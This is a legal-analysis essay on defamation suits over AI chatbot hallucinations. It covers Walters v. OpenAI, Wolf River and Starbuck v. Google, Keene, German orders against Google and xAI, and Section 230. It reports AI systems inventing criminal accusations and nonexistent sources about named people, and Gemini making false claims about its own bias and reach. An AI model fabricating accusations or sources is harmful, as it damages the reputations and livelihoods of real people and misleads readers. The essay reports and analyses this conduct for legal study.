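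The most important evidence on this point came from OpenAI's expert witness, Christopher White. He reported that every major language model sometimes invents information, that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce the problem, and that no company could check a chatbot's answers for accuracy as it writes them. Walters called no expert to reply, and he wrote that OpenAI had not denied negligence, although OpenAI had denied it in a separate part of its brief. Cason therefore had only one side's evidence about the standard of care, and she found that OpenAI led the industry in trying to prevent such errors. A court that hears a competing expert might decide differently.

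Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and so had to prove actual malice. Walters objected that a person can be a public figure only in a controversy that already exists, and that ChatGPT had invented this one. He also argued that OpenAI's repeated warnings that answers may be false showed it knew it was spreading falsehoods. OpenAI said the warnings showed care rather than recklessness, and that no employee had known about the output before Riehl saw it.

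The judge sided with OpenAI, in line with the usual rule that a general awareness of errors is not enough. But in Georgia, reckless disregard means being aware of the *likelihood* that one is circulating false information. A vendor would be much closer to meeting that standard if its own tests showed that its chatbot usually invents a summary when it cannot open a link, but Walters produced no such evidence.

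The last ground was damages. Walters admitted at his deposition that the output had not harmed him, and the judge held that this rebutted the usual presumption that a false accusation of crime does harm. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had not first asked for a retraction, as Georgia requires. Walters called such a request pointless, since OpenAI could not use a later chat to take back what it had displayed in an earlier one. Chatbots do differ from newspapers here, because a newspaper's correction reaches at least some of the original readers, while an update to a chatbot reaches only people who ask again. However, OpenAI had Riehl's account details and could have written to him.

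Any of the three grounds would have decided the case alone. Within the second ground, the negligence finding would also have been enough by itself, whereas the lack of actual malice defeated the claim only because Walters was a public figure. White's evidence was not essential to the findings on meaning and damages. Cason could have ruled for OpenAI on damages without mentioning disclaimers, which is one reason to be careful about treating her decision as a rule about them. Another is that other courts do not have to follow a state trial court's decision.

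### Whether a general warning can excuse a specific accusation

Suppose Ellen Marsh, the hypothetical bookkeeper, applies to rent a flat. The landlord looks her up on a chatbot and reads that she went to prison for embezzlement. Below the answer is a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. The notice applies equally to her job, her home town and her supposed conviction, so it doesn't help him tell which is wrong. Even if he thinks there is only a one in five chance that the story is true, he may well choose another tenant.

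The Georgia ruling is weakest on this point, because it does not separate what a statement means from whether the reader believes it. Someone reading satire understands that the writer is not asserting a fact, whereas Riehl understood that the output accused Walters of embezzlement but doubted that it was true. OpenAI did cite Georgia authority that a statement is not defamatory if the people who read it did not take it as factual. That rule fits Riehl, who found out the truth within two hours, but it would not fit the landlord, who never calls anyone.

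Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". He cited *Smith v. Stewart*, a 2008 Georgia appeals decision under which labelling a book "fiction" does not by itself protect the publisher from liability if readers could reasonably take the passages about the plaintiff as real. OpenAI cited cases in which cautious wording had protected a speaker, but most of them help OpenAI less than it suggested. In *Pace v. Baker-White* (2020), for example, the hedges were phrases such as "we believe", attached to the disputed statements themselves. OpenAI's closest case was *Eros v. Mangrove Partners* (2021), in which a New York court gave weight to a disclaimer about the accuracy of any information in a report. Walters answered that the statement in that case was a prediction about what an audit would prove.

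Vendors also advise users to check what they read, but checking does not always expose the error. Quinn Emanuel describes *Battle v. Microsoft*, in which Microsoft's Bing search engine merged information about Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with information about Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. A reader who looked up the conviction would have found that it was real. The court sent the case to arbitration in October 2024, so it has not produced a ruling on whether warnings help the vendor.

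OpenAI told the Georgia court that the outcome would have been the same for a newspaper, book or blog. That may be true of Walters's failure to prove damages, but it is doubtful that disclaimers would have had the same effect. If a newspaper printed a warning under its masthead that its stories might contain errors and then reported that Marsh had been to prison, readers would still take the report as news. They already know that newspapers make mistakes. The warning would also be a poor substitute for checking the story or leaving it out, which the newspaper could have done.

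In the ruling's defence, Cason did not hold that a general notice is enough. Riehl had received a specific warning about the specific link, had the real complaint in front of him, and knew the man. A chatbot also differs from a newspaper in ways that matter to a reasonable reader, who can ask it questions and press for details. AEI, a Washington think tank, published a defence of the outcome which emphasises that vendors have a reason to disclose what is wrong with their products if warnings count in court. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing for the media law blog Inforrm in July 2026, found the result difficult to dispute on its facts, but expected a similar claimant to struggle in England, where the law requires serious harm to reputation.

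This is a good defence of the judgment for OpenAI, but it gives much less support to a general rule about disclaimers. The incentive AEI describes also depends on courts considering how informative a warning is. If a standard disclaimer under every answer gives a vendor the same protection as a message that the chatbot could not open the document, the vendor has little legal reason to provide the more specific warning.

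### Whether efforts to improve are a defence

Negligence law has always let defendants show that they took care, and a vendor that works hard to reduce false answers ought to be better off than one that does not. Rewarding that work becomes a problem only if courts consider a vendor's general record of improvement instead of the particular failure. In Walters's case, Riehl used ChatGPT on May 3, 2023, so OpenAI's changes to later versions cannot show that it took reasonable care with the version he used.

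In his chat, ChatGPT correctly stated that it could not open the link, then dropped that answer when he entered the address again. An opposing expert could have asked whether OpenAI could have made it keep to its first answer at a reasonable cost. If so, pointing out that OpenAI's models were better than its rivals' on average would be a weak reply, but if not, the defence would be strong. Walters offered no evidence either way.

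*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that a company as large as OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard by which a court then judges it, while smaller vendors may struggle to meet that standard. OpenAI's brief quotes a Georgia decision that the profession sets the standard "to a substantial degree", which could make inventing accusations acceptable if every vendor's chatbot does it.

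An industry standard changes as products do. Once one vendor finds a cheap way to stop a chatbot from summarising pages it has not accessed, a plaintiff can ask why another vendor still lacks it a year later. Constant improvement therefore helps the vendors that are ahead and raises the standard for everyone else, but it does not protect a vendor that improves its product in general without fixing a known and fixable problem.

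### Wolf River Electric and the search summary

Wolf River, whose legal name is LTL LED, LLC, sells solar installations from Isanti, Minnesota. In late 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to its complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had searched Google and read that Wolf River had settled a suit by Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River. The company blames AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results, and sued Google for defamation in state court in March 2025.

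The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint at length. The complaint alleges that Google cited numerous sources for the false statements, none of which contained the information. It also describes a customer who contacted Wolf River on March 5, 2025, worried by claims that the company was being sued over hidden fees and high-pressure selling. The chief executive told the customer that the claims were false, but the customer still cancelled a $150,000 contract.

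If Wolf River can prove these allegations, its case is much stronger than Walters's on meaning. Riehl could check the story by calling the supposed plaintiff. Wolf River's customer heard a denial from the company, which had an obvious interest in denying the story, and saw a summary with citations that seemed to confirm it. Cancelling a contract is also good evidence that someone took a statement seriously. Google could still argue that it warned users of possible inaccuracies, as it has in another defamation suit over its AI tools.

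Wolf River would also find fault easier to prove, because it appears not to be a public figure and so would have to show only negligence. It would still need the kind of evidence that Walters failed to produce. The citations may help, because an expert could argue that a careful vendor would check whether the pages it cites support an accusation before displaying it. This is a narrower task than checking everything a chatbot might write. Google could reply that such checks are unreliable, or too slow for a search engine.

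Wolf River wrote to Google in March 2025 that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and in June it put its damages at $110 million to $210 million. But the cancellations described in the complaint add up to hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Quinn Emanuel. Wolf River will therefore have to show that many other customers stayed away because of Google. It has also claimed presumed damages. But a court may well treat an accusation that a company cheated consumers as a matter of public concern, and Wolf River would then need to prove actual malice to get presumed damages.

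No court appears to have ruled on any of this yet. Google moved the case to federal court on June 9, 2025, but on January 9, 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had acted too late. Google had 30 days to move the case after learning that more than $75,000 was at stake, and it had learned this from the March letter. The decision has no bearing on whether Google defamed anyone.

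In 2026, a Munich court held Google responsible for a similar error and temporarily ordered it to stop making the false claims. According to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*, people who searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the word "scam" got an AI Overview that began "Yes" and attributed dubious business practices to the company, which Google's system had confused with other businesses. The ruling applies German law and is not final. Google said it would appeal, and told reporters that it works to ensure that "the overwhelming majority of responses provide accurate information", as quoted in Security Management.

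### When warnings lose their force

Google's statement is probably true, but it makes the claim about expectation harder to defend, because a vendor cannot easily tell the public that its answers are nearly always right and then tell a court that no reasonable person would believe one. Quinn Emanuel, which advises both companies and plaintiffs, doubts that courts will let disclaimers limit liability much while vendors market AI tools as accurate research assistants. Tedone expects the Georgia court's assumption about readers to become harder to sustain as people come to rely on AI at work.

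Suppose four in ten of the criminal accusations a chatbot makes against named people are false. A sensible reader would ignore them until she had checked. After two years of updates, only one in 500 is false. She would now be unwise to ignore them, although the warning under each answer has not changed. Fewer people are falsely accused, but those who are have more trouble persuading anyone that the chatbot is wrong. The same updates help the vendor show that it was careful but make it harder to argue that nobody would have believed the output.

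ChatGPT has already changed in this way. Cason relied partly on the facts that the version Riehl used could not open the link and that its training data ended before the lawsuit began. OpenAI has since added web search, as it pointed out in response to Holmen's complaint. A user whose chatbot searches the web and cites what it finds has less reason than Riehl had to assume that it is making things up.

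Vendors can reply that the public now knows far more about hallucinations than it did in 2023, so even a short notice reminds people of something they already understand. Courts may accept this for some users. But the Delaware Superior Court, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), declined to apply the Georgia ruling before discovery, and under the EU's 2024 product liability rules a warning does not cure a defect. A vendor would have a better defence if it warned about the particular answer, for instance by stating next to an accusation that none of the cited pages supports it, although a vendor that can detect this could also leave the accusation out.

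## What a vendor knew about an earlier version: Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker in Tennessee, told Google in 2023 that its chatbot Bard was producing false stories about him. Google later merged Bard into a newer product, Gemini. In 2025, Google's AI tools allegedly generated statements accusing him of sexual assault, stalking and a shooting, and he sued for defamation. Both sides treat him as a public figure for now, so he has to prove actual malice. Because he first complained about a product that Google has since replaced, his case tests the claim that a vendor's knowledge of earlier failures does not carry over to a new version. In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, but it did not decide whether any of his allegations is true.

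### The complaints and the outputs

According to Starbuck's *Complaint*, the trouble began in December 2023, when he learned that Bard was describing him as an admirer of the white supremacist Richard Spencer. When he asked for sources, Bard listed articles, videos and books that did not exist. On December 13 he asked for a correction in a post on X that tagged Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee who knew two engineers working on Bard and Gemini, contacted him the same day, and he emailed her the details.

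On February 8, 2024, Google combined Bard with Gemini under the Gemini name. Two weeks later, Starbuck complained on X again and also tagged Jack Krawczyk, a senior director for Bard. Krawczyk then began following Starbuck's account. On February 24, Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help and had resigned the day before.

The complaint contains little about the next 17 months. Starbuck's lawyers then wrote to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and Google's legal support team confirmed receipt. All 22 outputs he is suing over came later, between August 14 and October 17. The complaint attributes 14 of them to Gemma, a Google model that developers can download, and six to Gemini. The source of the other two is less clear, but Google had dropped the Bard name 18 months earlier.

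When Starbuck sued, however, a Google spokesperson told reporters that most of his allegations related to Bard hallucinations, which the company had addressed in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. The statements listed in the lawsuit do not fit Google's description of an old error that had been fixed.

### What the judge had to decide

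Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss on July 24, 2026. Google had argued that Starbuck failed to properly allege that anyone else had received the outputs, that Google had acted with actual malice, or that he had suffered the kind of damage Tennessee law requires. Google did not rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's content.

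At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, so a ruling against the vendor does not establish that it is liable. Adams described this as a test of possibility, whereas federal courts require plausibility. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a podcast with the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, describes Delaware's rules as "unusually permissive".

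Google lost easily on damages because Starbuck had described his fear that someone would attack him or his family, and Tennessee law recognizes emotional distress as an injury.

Publication was a harder issue. Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had seen the outputs, and that two strangers had approached him in 2025. One was a woman whose mothers' group had read about assault allegations in a "biography" from Google's AI. The other believed that Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Adams ruled that Starbuck did not yet have to name them, although his lawyer conceded at the hearing that he eventually would. Google also argued that Starbuck had "himself elicited at least some" of the answers (quoted in Mind Matters, 2025). This could matter a great deal later, because an answer that only Starbuck read does not count as published. The complaint attributes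 some of the August 15 outputs to a third party's questions but usually does not identify who entered the prompts.

In Starbuck's earlier suit, against Meta, it was more obvious who had read the chatbot's claim about him. He learned in August 2024 that the chatbot had linked him to the Capitol riot when a Harley-Davidson dealership that disliked his campaign against the company posted a screenshot, according to Fortune. He sued in April 2025, and the case settled that August. Meta hired him to advise it on "ideological and political bias" in its chatbot, and the exact terms remain secret, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. Because the case settled, other plaintiffs can learn little from it about how a court would have ruled.

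Google also pointed to its disclaimers and to OpenAI's victory over Mark Walters in Georgia. Adams declined to consider the disclaimers yet, because the complaint does not mention any and she could not tell which users had seen which wording. She also said that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. If the case reaches trial, evidence that a reader disbelieved the outputs will therefore help Google less than the journalist Frederick Riehl's disbelief helped OpenAI, but Google can still argue that no reasonable person would have taken the outputs as fact.

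### The chatbot's "admissions"

Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from Gemini itself. Its answers to questions included statements that it had given false information about him to "approximately 2,843,917 unique users" and that the falsehoods came from "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams inferred from the first statement that other people had received the 22 outputs, and she treated the second as support for actual malice. She reasoned that nobody had yet established what Google's AI could do, so it might be able to track its users and understand its own design.

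This is possible in the sense that Delaware law requires, but it is a poor account of how chatbots work. A language model describes its own history the same way it generates a false criminal record, by choosing likely words. It has no access to the number of people who have asked about Starbuck unless the vendor connects it to those records. The complaint itself gives a good reason to doubt Gemini's confession. In 2023, Bard told Starbuck that Google had acknowledged its error and apologised to him, which he says never happened.

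In *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), Volokh calls these statements "red herrings" and doubts that they are evidence of anything. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (AEI, 2026), Clay Calvert singles out the theory of malice as "sensational", a word Adams had also used.

Adams did not find that the statements were true, and discovery should provide better evidence. Google's records, if it kept them, could show how many people asked about Starbuck and what they read. Without the figure of 2.8 million, Starbuck can point only to his family, his colleagues and two strangers. That may be enough to prove that someone read a few of the outputs, but it would not prove publication on a mass scale.

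### Whether complaints about Bard count against Gemini

Google argued that the complaints of 2023 and 2024 concerned a different product and different statements. Adams accepted that the complaints were about Bard and that Starbuck was not suing over Bard's statements. But because Google had combined the two products, she thought they might be less distinct than Google suggested and wrote that they "may share a defamatory design". She therefore refused to disregard the early complaints completely.

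Her answer means that a vendor cannot have old complaints thrown out at the start of a case merely by pointing to a new name or model. She noted that Google had cited no binding decision holding that the complaints were no evidence at all, but she left open whether they were strong evidence.

She also did not explain what a shared design would be. The merger of the names proves little, because vendors often replace the model behind a name. Starbuck will need documents showing that something relevant carried over, such as training data, a missing filter or a decision not to fix a known weakness. He can already point to one failure that recurred. In 2023 Bard supported its accusations with articles that did not exist, some supposedly from the Daily Beast, and Gemma and Gemini allegedly did the same in 2025. But the accusations had changed from sympathy with a white supremacist to sexual assault.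 Google could have learned from the early complaints that its products invented sources about Starbuck, but not that a later product would call him a rapist.

Adams noted that courts have treated fabricating a story as evidence of actual malice. That makes sense when a reporter invents a source, because the reporter knows it is invented, but it works less well when a model generates a fake source and no employee has read the answer.

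The letters to Google's legal department are better evidence, because both came before all 22 outputs. But neither side gave the judge copies, and she accepted that the letters might have identified the same 22 statements. That could be true only if Google's tools had already been making those accusations before August 12. If the letters described other falsehoods, Starbuck would have to argue from the tools' general tendency to invent things about him.

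Starbuck must also prove what particular people at Google knew. A company has no single state of mind, so US courts require a plaintiff to bring actual malice "home" to the individuals responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, those are usually a reporter and an editor, but at Google they might be engineers, safety staff, managers or lawyers. Google argued that notice to its lawyers was not enough. Adams declined to rule the lawyers out, because managing an AI tool is "certainly a team effort". At trial, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence, which is more than the usual civil standard. The best evidence would be internal messages showing that his letters reached someone who could have changed the product and chose not to. An obvious place to look first is Sonnenberg's attempts to help him in 2023 and 2024.

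This requirement gives vendors a reason to keep complaints away from their engineers. Courts can limit this tactic by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as recklessness, but a plaintiff would first have to show that the avoidance was deliberate.

### Liability after a specific complaint

A specific complaint offers a way around some of these problems. In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh (2023) set out an approach under which an AI company can be liable if it does nothing after someone tells it that its product is making a particular false statement. He applied the same idea to Starbuck's case. Actual malice would require knowledge by Google, not its chatbot, and might be shown if Google's executives and lawyers knew about the false statements and the company kept publishing them.

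The rule resembles the one for booksellers, who become responsible when they learn that a book is defamatory. It also suits AI vendors, whose staff don't read answers before users do but can read complaints. Ellen Marsh, the hypothetical bookkeeper whom a chatbot falsely describes as an embezzler, would need to keep a copy of the answer, her letter and any later answer that repeated the accusation. She would not need to rerun the old version or explain why it failed. The law firm Benesch similarly calls a single hallucination "a hard case" and expects stronger claims to involve repeated false outputs, notice to the vendor and a failure to correct them.

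Under this approach, a plaintiff who is a public figure has no remedy for the first injury. The approach also depends on complaints being true. A person who went to prison can write to the vendor and deny it, and a vendor that fears liability may remove the true statement because checking is expensive. Volokh acknowledges that liability for AI output may require judges and juries without technical training to decide which designs are feasible, but he points out that they already face this difficulty with cars and medicines.

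### When a falsehood returns

If a new version repeats the accusation against Marsh after she has complained, the vendor may say that it knew only about the old version. But Marsh told the vendor a fact about herself, that she had never been to prison, and the vendor still knows that fact after an update.

The vendor's better argument is that it reasonably believed the new version would not repeat the accusation. Whether that works depends on what it did after her complaint. If it asked the new version about Marsh several hundred times, in different words, and got no accusation, it has a good answer to a charge of recklessness even if the accusation later reappears. If it released the new version without asking about her at all, it had little basis for that belief.

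The result is less clear if the new version accuses Marsh of forgery, because nobody had told the vendor about that accusation. But if her letter said that she had no criminal record of any kind, the vendor already had her word that a forgery conviction was false too. A broad denial is therefore more useful than a complaint about one sentence. It would also have helped Starbuck, because several outputs invented convictions for him.

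A case in Illinois involves both kinds of repetition. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and then worked as a prison informant against a suspected serial killer. He alleges that Google's AI Overviews stated in May and June 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. He says he complained three times, and that each time Google apologised and blamed its AI, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026).

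On September 14, 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin allowed the claim to proceed on three of the four statements. Because he applied the stricter federal standard, his ruling is a somewhat better sign for plaintiffs than the one in Delaware. He left the question of a disclaimer for later. He distinguished the Georgia case because a person who searches for Keene's net worth wants facts, "not AI work product".

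Keene filed an amended complaint a month later, alleging that on June 15, 2026, an AI Overview again described him as serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). That repeats one of the 2025 statements almost exactly. If Keene can prove the new allegation, along with the complaints and apologies, Google could hardly claim it did not know the statement was false. The court treats him as a limited public figure, so he still has to prove actual malice.

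The complaint also lists new statements from 2026, such as "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. These are weaker evidence of what Google knew. They differ from the murder accusation and are closer to the truth, because Keene pleaded guilty to a drug offence, though he denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin. Keene presents everything as one failure lasting 17 months, but a court may well treat the repeated statement and the new ones separately. Google had not responded by mid-October.

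### Filters and people who share a name

To keep an accusation from returning, a vendor needs more than a better model. Suppose a new version repeats the accusation against Marsh in one of every 1,000 answers about her, and people ask about her 5,000 times a year. The chance of a year with no accusation is less than 1 percent. If the vendor adds a filter that catches 99 of every 100 accusations, the chance rises to about 95 percent. The vendor can also keep the filter when it replaces the model.

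The simplest filter blocks every answer containing the name "Ellen Marsh". It would protect the bookkeeper but harm everyone else with her name. A dentist called Ellen Marsh would disappear from the chatbot's answers, and patients might not find her. The filter would also hurt the bookkeeper if she wanted new clients to find her.

A narrower filter could block her name only when it appears with words such as "prison" or "embezzlement". That would still allow output about the dentist, but it would hide the record of an Ellen Marsh who really had embezzled. The problem is realistic, since Microsoft's search engine mixed up an aerospace educator and a convicted terrorist whose first names differ only in the order of two letters. A filter on Keene's name and "prison" would also suppress the true story he told in his memoir, which Apple TV turned into a series.

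Checking each accusation against the pages the product used would be better. The Munich regional court thought Google could do this for AI Overviews in its judgment on the publisher Verlagshaus24 (LG München I, 2026), because Google could compare its own summary with the websites' text without contacting their owners. The court had only the parties' submissions on this point and did not test how well such a check would work at the scale of a search engine. A chatbot that answers from its weights may have no page to compare its answer with.

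Filters also work only where the vendor runs the product. In November 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, about whom Gemma had also generated false statements, complained to Pichai that Google had only removed the model from its own AI Studio service. Blackburn (2025) wrote that developers had already exported the weights and used them in hundreds of applications, and that Google acknowledged they still had access. She also argued that Gemini's failure to repeat the accusation proved that Google could have prevented it. One better answer from another model doesn't prove that, but it would be a reasonable starting point for an expert. Much like a manufacturer that has sold a ladder, Google can warn people about a downloaded copy of Gemma but cannot update it, so it cannot argue in its defence that the faulty version is gone.

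### Whether each answer is a new publication

In most US states, one print run of a book counts as a single publication, however many people read it, and the time limit for suing starts when the book comes out. This rule protects publishers from new lawsuits each time someone reads an old copy. A second edition starts a new time limit.

A chatbot composes each answer when a user asks, so the answer is more like a new edition than an old copy. Between two answers, the vendor may have received a complaint, changed the model or added a filter, so it makes sense to ask what the vendor knew when each answer appeared. Starbuck and Keene have both listed their outputs by date. Adams did not rule on the question, but her emphasis on letters that came before the outputs fits this approach.

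Treating every answer as a separate publication could expose a vendor to thousands of claims over one error, so a court might reasonably group identical answers from one version together. But a vendor would have difficulty arguing both that all its answers since 2023 are one publication and that each version is a separate product it knew nothing about.

### Orders that cover later versions

A plaintiff who mainly wants the falsehood to stop may do better in Germany, where the defendant's knowledge matters less. The Munich court explained that a person does not have to prove fault to obtain an order against someone who violates their rights. On February 2, 2026, Verlagshaus24 and a company belonging to it asked Google to stop linking them to fraud. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used and referred them to an online form. They submitted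 the form, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

By the time of the judgment in May, Google's summary had changed and now warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious business. Google argued that revision through machine learning had removed the old text, so there was no longer a danger of repetition. The court accepted that the text had changed but still banned most of the statements, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and the court could not rule out that Google's algorithms would change the summary again and bring back the accusations.

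The Hamburg regional court, LG Hamburg (2025), had already made a similar interim order against xAI. On August 6, 2025, Grok told a user on X that Campact, a German campaigning association, received a large share of its money from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money, and xAI offered no evidence to the contrary. The court held xAI responsible for the statement because the company had adopted Grok's posts by presenting them on Grok's account. Each breach of the order can cost xAI up to €250,000.

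The Hamburg order prohibits a statement and does not mention any version of Grok, so replacing the model would not free xAI from it. But the order refers to one post, so it is arguable whether it covers a later answer in different words. heise online's *LG Hamburg* interprets the order as requiring xAI to ensure that Grok no longer makes the false claim, and reports that Grok answered correctly in a test. The order is provisional, and xAI could still win the main proceedings.

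American courts are much more reluctant to forbid speech before a trial. Starbuck would probably have to win his case first, and by then Google will likely have replaced Gemini's model several times.

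## Section 230: whether a chatbot's answer counts as someone else's content

Google could have tried a simpler defence against Starbuck under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 federal law protects websites from liability for what other people post on them, even if the sites ignore complaints. If it also covered chatbots' answers, it would hardly matter who at Google had read Starbuck's letters, or whether Bard and Gemini were one product or two. But it covers an answer only if someone other than the chatbot's vendor provided it.

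### The text and its origin

In 1991, a federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe like a bookseller because it had not reviewed the disputed material. Four years later, a New York state court treated CompuServe's rival Prodigy like a newspaper because Prodigy screened its message boards for offensive posts. A service could increase its liability by trying to clean up its site. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden introduced a bill in 1995 to remove that penalty. The bill's language became part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, according to the digital rights group EFF (2019).

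Under subsection (c)(1), a court may not treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of "any information provided by another information content provider." The statute, reprinted in *47 USCS § 230*, defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. The words "in part" mean that a sentence can have two providers, so a website that helped develop a user's post can't avoid liability by attributing the post to the user.

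Where the protection applies, it is very strong, and it holds even after the company receives a complaint. In 1997 AOL defeated a suit over defamatory posts, although the victim had complained to it. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a California ruling from July 2025 in favour of a website that refused to take down accusations even though the user who wrote them had agreed to their removal. A bookseller, by contrast, would have become responsible once told about the material. If a chatbot had the same protection, the letter that Ellen Marsh, the hypothetical bookkeeper, sent to the vendor would not help her in a defamation suit.

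### The argument for immunity

If Marsh sued, the vendor could argue as follows:

1. The vendor provides an interactive computer service.
2. Marsh's claim treats the vendor as the publisher or speaker of the answer.
3. Another information content provider supplied the information in the answer.
4. Therefore, Section 230 bars the claim.

Premise 1, that a chatbot is an "interactive computer service", is easy to satisfy. *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* defines the term to cover any service that gives multiple users access to a server, as well as providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content".

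Premise 2 depends on the type of lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that courts look at whether liability would rest on the defendant's activity as a publisher. A defamation claim meets that test because publication is one of its elements. The user whom a chatbot told to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine can more easily argue that his claim does not, because he can sue over the product's design. In 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from claims that it had designed Instagram to exploit children's vulnerabilities and misled consumers about the app's safety. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) criticises the court for reinterpreting the statute from scratch when courts had already issued more than a thousand decisions on it.

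Premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument. The "other" provider could be the user, but a user who types "Who is Ellen Marsh?" has not accused her of anything. It could be the people who wrote the training data, but the vendor would have to show that one of them had accused her. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) raises the possibility that it is the chatbot itself. However, the definition requires a "person or entity", and a chatbot has no money to pay damages. Volokh has objected that immunity for AI libel would leave the injured person with no recourse "against anyone".

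Even a vendor that can point to another provider of the content must deal with the words "in part", which courts have read narrowly. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, asked whether a website had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Under that test, a site that corrects the spelling in a user's libel keeps its immunity, but a site that deletes "not" from "did not steal the artwork" loses it, because the deletion creates the libel.

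### What the statute's authors and its defenders think

Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, both reject immunity for chatbots. Cox told The Washington Post in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates illegal content, "Section 230 will not be a defense", as Brown reports. Wyden took the same position that year. Their 2023 views are informative but not binding, because Congress voted only on the text in 1996.

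Justice Neil Gorsuch also commented on generative AI in February 2023, during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He suggested that AI which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content and so falls outside the law's protection. Those verbs come from the statute's list of what access software does, which helps to decide who runs an interactive computer service (premise 1) but does not settle whose information an answer contains. A vendor therefore can't win on premise 3 merely by calling its summaries "digests". The Court sent the case back without interpreting Section 230. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* treats the statute's application to generative AI products as an open question.

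The best precedents for the vendor come from search engine cases. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Texas man sued Google because its snippet of a legal index ran his name together with the words "indecency with a child", which belonged to the case listed before his. A federal appeals court held that Google was immune, although its software had produced the misleading excerpt and Google had kept it up after he complained. The vendor would argue that a chatbot also rearranges other people's text automatically. But every word of the snippet was on the page Google had indexed, which is not true of most chatbot answers.

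Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, distinguishes "extractive" AI, which pulls quotations and sources as a search engine does, from chatbots that generate new text. She thinks immunity often still covers extraction, but that generated text looks much more like authored speech (Nolan, 2025, *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*). The same article gives the vendor's reply, that an algorithm's owner should not be responsible for its output if it processes every user's input neutrally.

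Defenders of immunity make the practical argument that liability would suppress useful tools. Brown expects some companies, especially small ones, to decide that the legal risk is too great. She opposes a law that would rule out immunity in every case, but she does not argue for immunity in most cases.

### Four outputs

Suppose a local blog falsely reports that police questioned Marsh about missing money. A user asks a chatbot about her, and it gives one of these answers:

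- **Verbatim quotation:** it quotes the blog's sentence and links to the page.
- **Faithful summary:** "A local blog reports that police questioned Marsh about missing money."
- **Summary with an added falsehood:** "Police questioned Marsh about missing money, and she later went to prison."
- **Pure invention:** there is no blog, and it answers that Marsh went to prison for embezzlement.

The vendor has a good case for immunity on the quotation. According to the roundup on Eric Goldman's blog, an Illinois court held in October 2025 that Google could not be the publisher of other people's articles merely because they appeared in its search results. But framing can weaken that case. In *Chabot v. Frazier* (2025), a Texas appeals court decided that a man had not established immunity for republishing a news story about a Texas legislator under his own headline, allegedly knowing that the story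 was inaccurate and that the broadcaster had corrected it. A chatbot that introduces the quoted blog sentence with "Yes, she is dishonest" would raise a similar problem.

The faithful summary is the hardest of the four because the model chose the words but the false claim came from the blog. Under the *Roommates.com* test, the vendor should probably win, because it added nothing that made the sentence defamatory. But the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) that even a summary of user reviews may count as new content. If the chatbot omits "A local blog reports that" and states the questioning as fact, Marsh can also argue that it removed the reader's main reason for caution.

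The vendor should lose on the added falsehood, because the blog is the source for the questioning but not for the claim about prison. In *Paul v. Brattin* (2025), a federal court in Missouri divided a post on X in the same way. A state senator had reposted a false claim that a man was the Kansas City parade shooter and an "illegal immigrant", and had added a demand to close the border. The judge held that Section 230 did not cover what the senator had added. If Wolf River Electric is right that none of the pages Google cited mentioned a government lawsuit, Section 230 should not cover the AI Overview's claim about one either. The vendor can argue that its software treats every page neutrally, but that does not make anyone else the author of the claim about prison.

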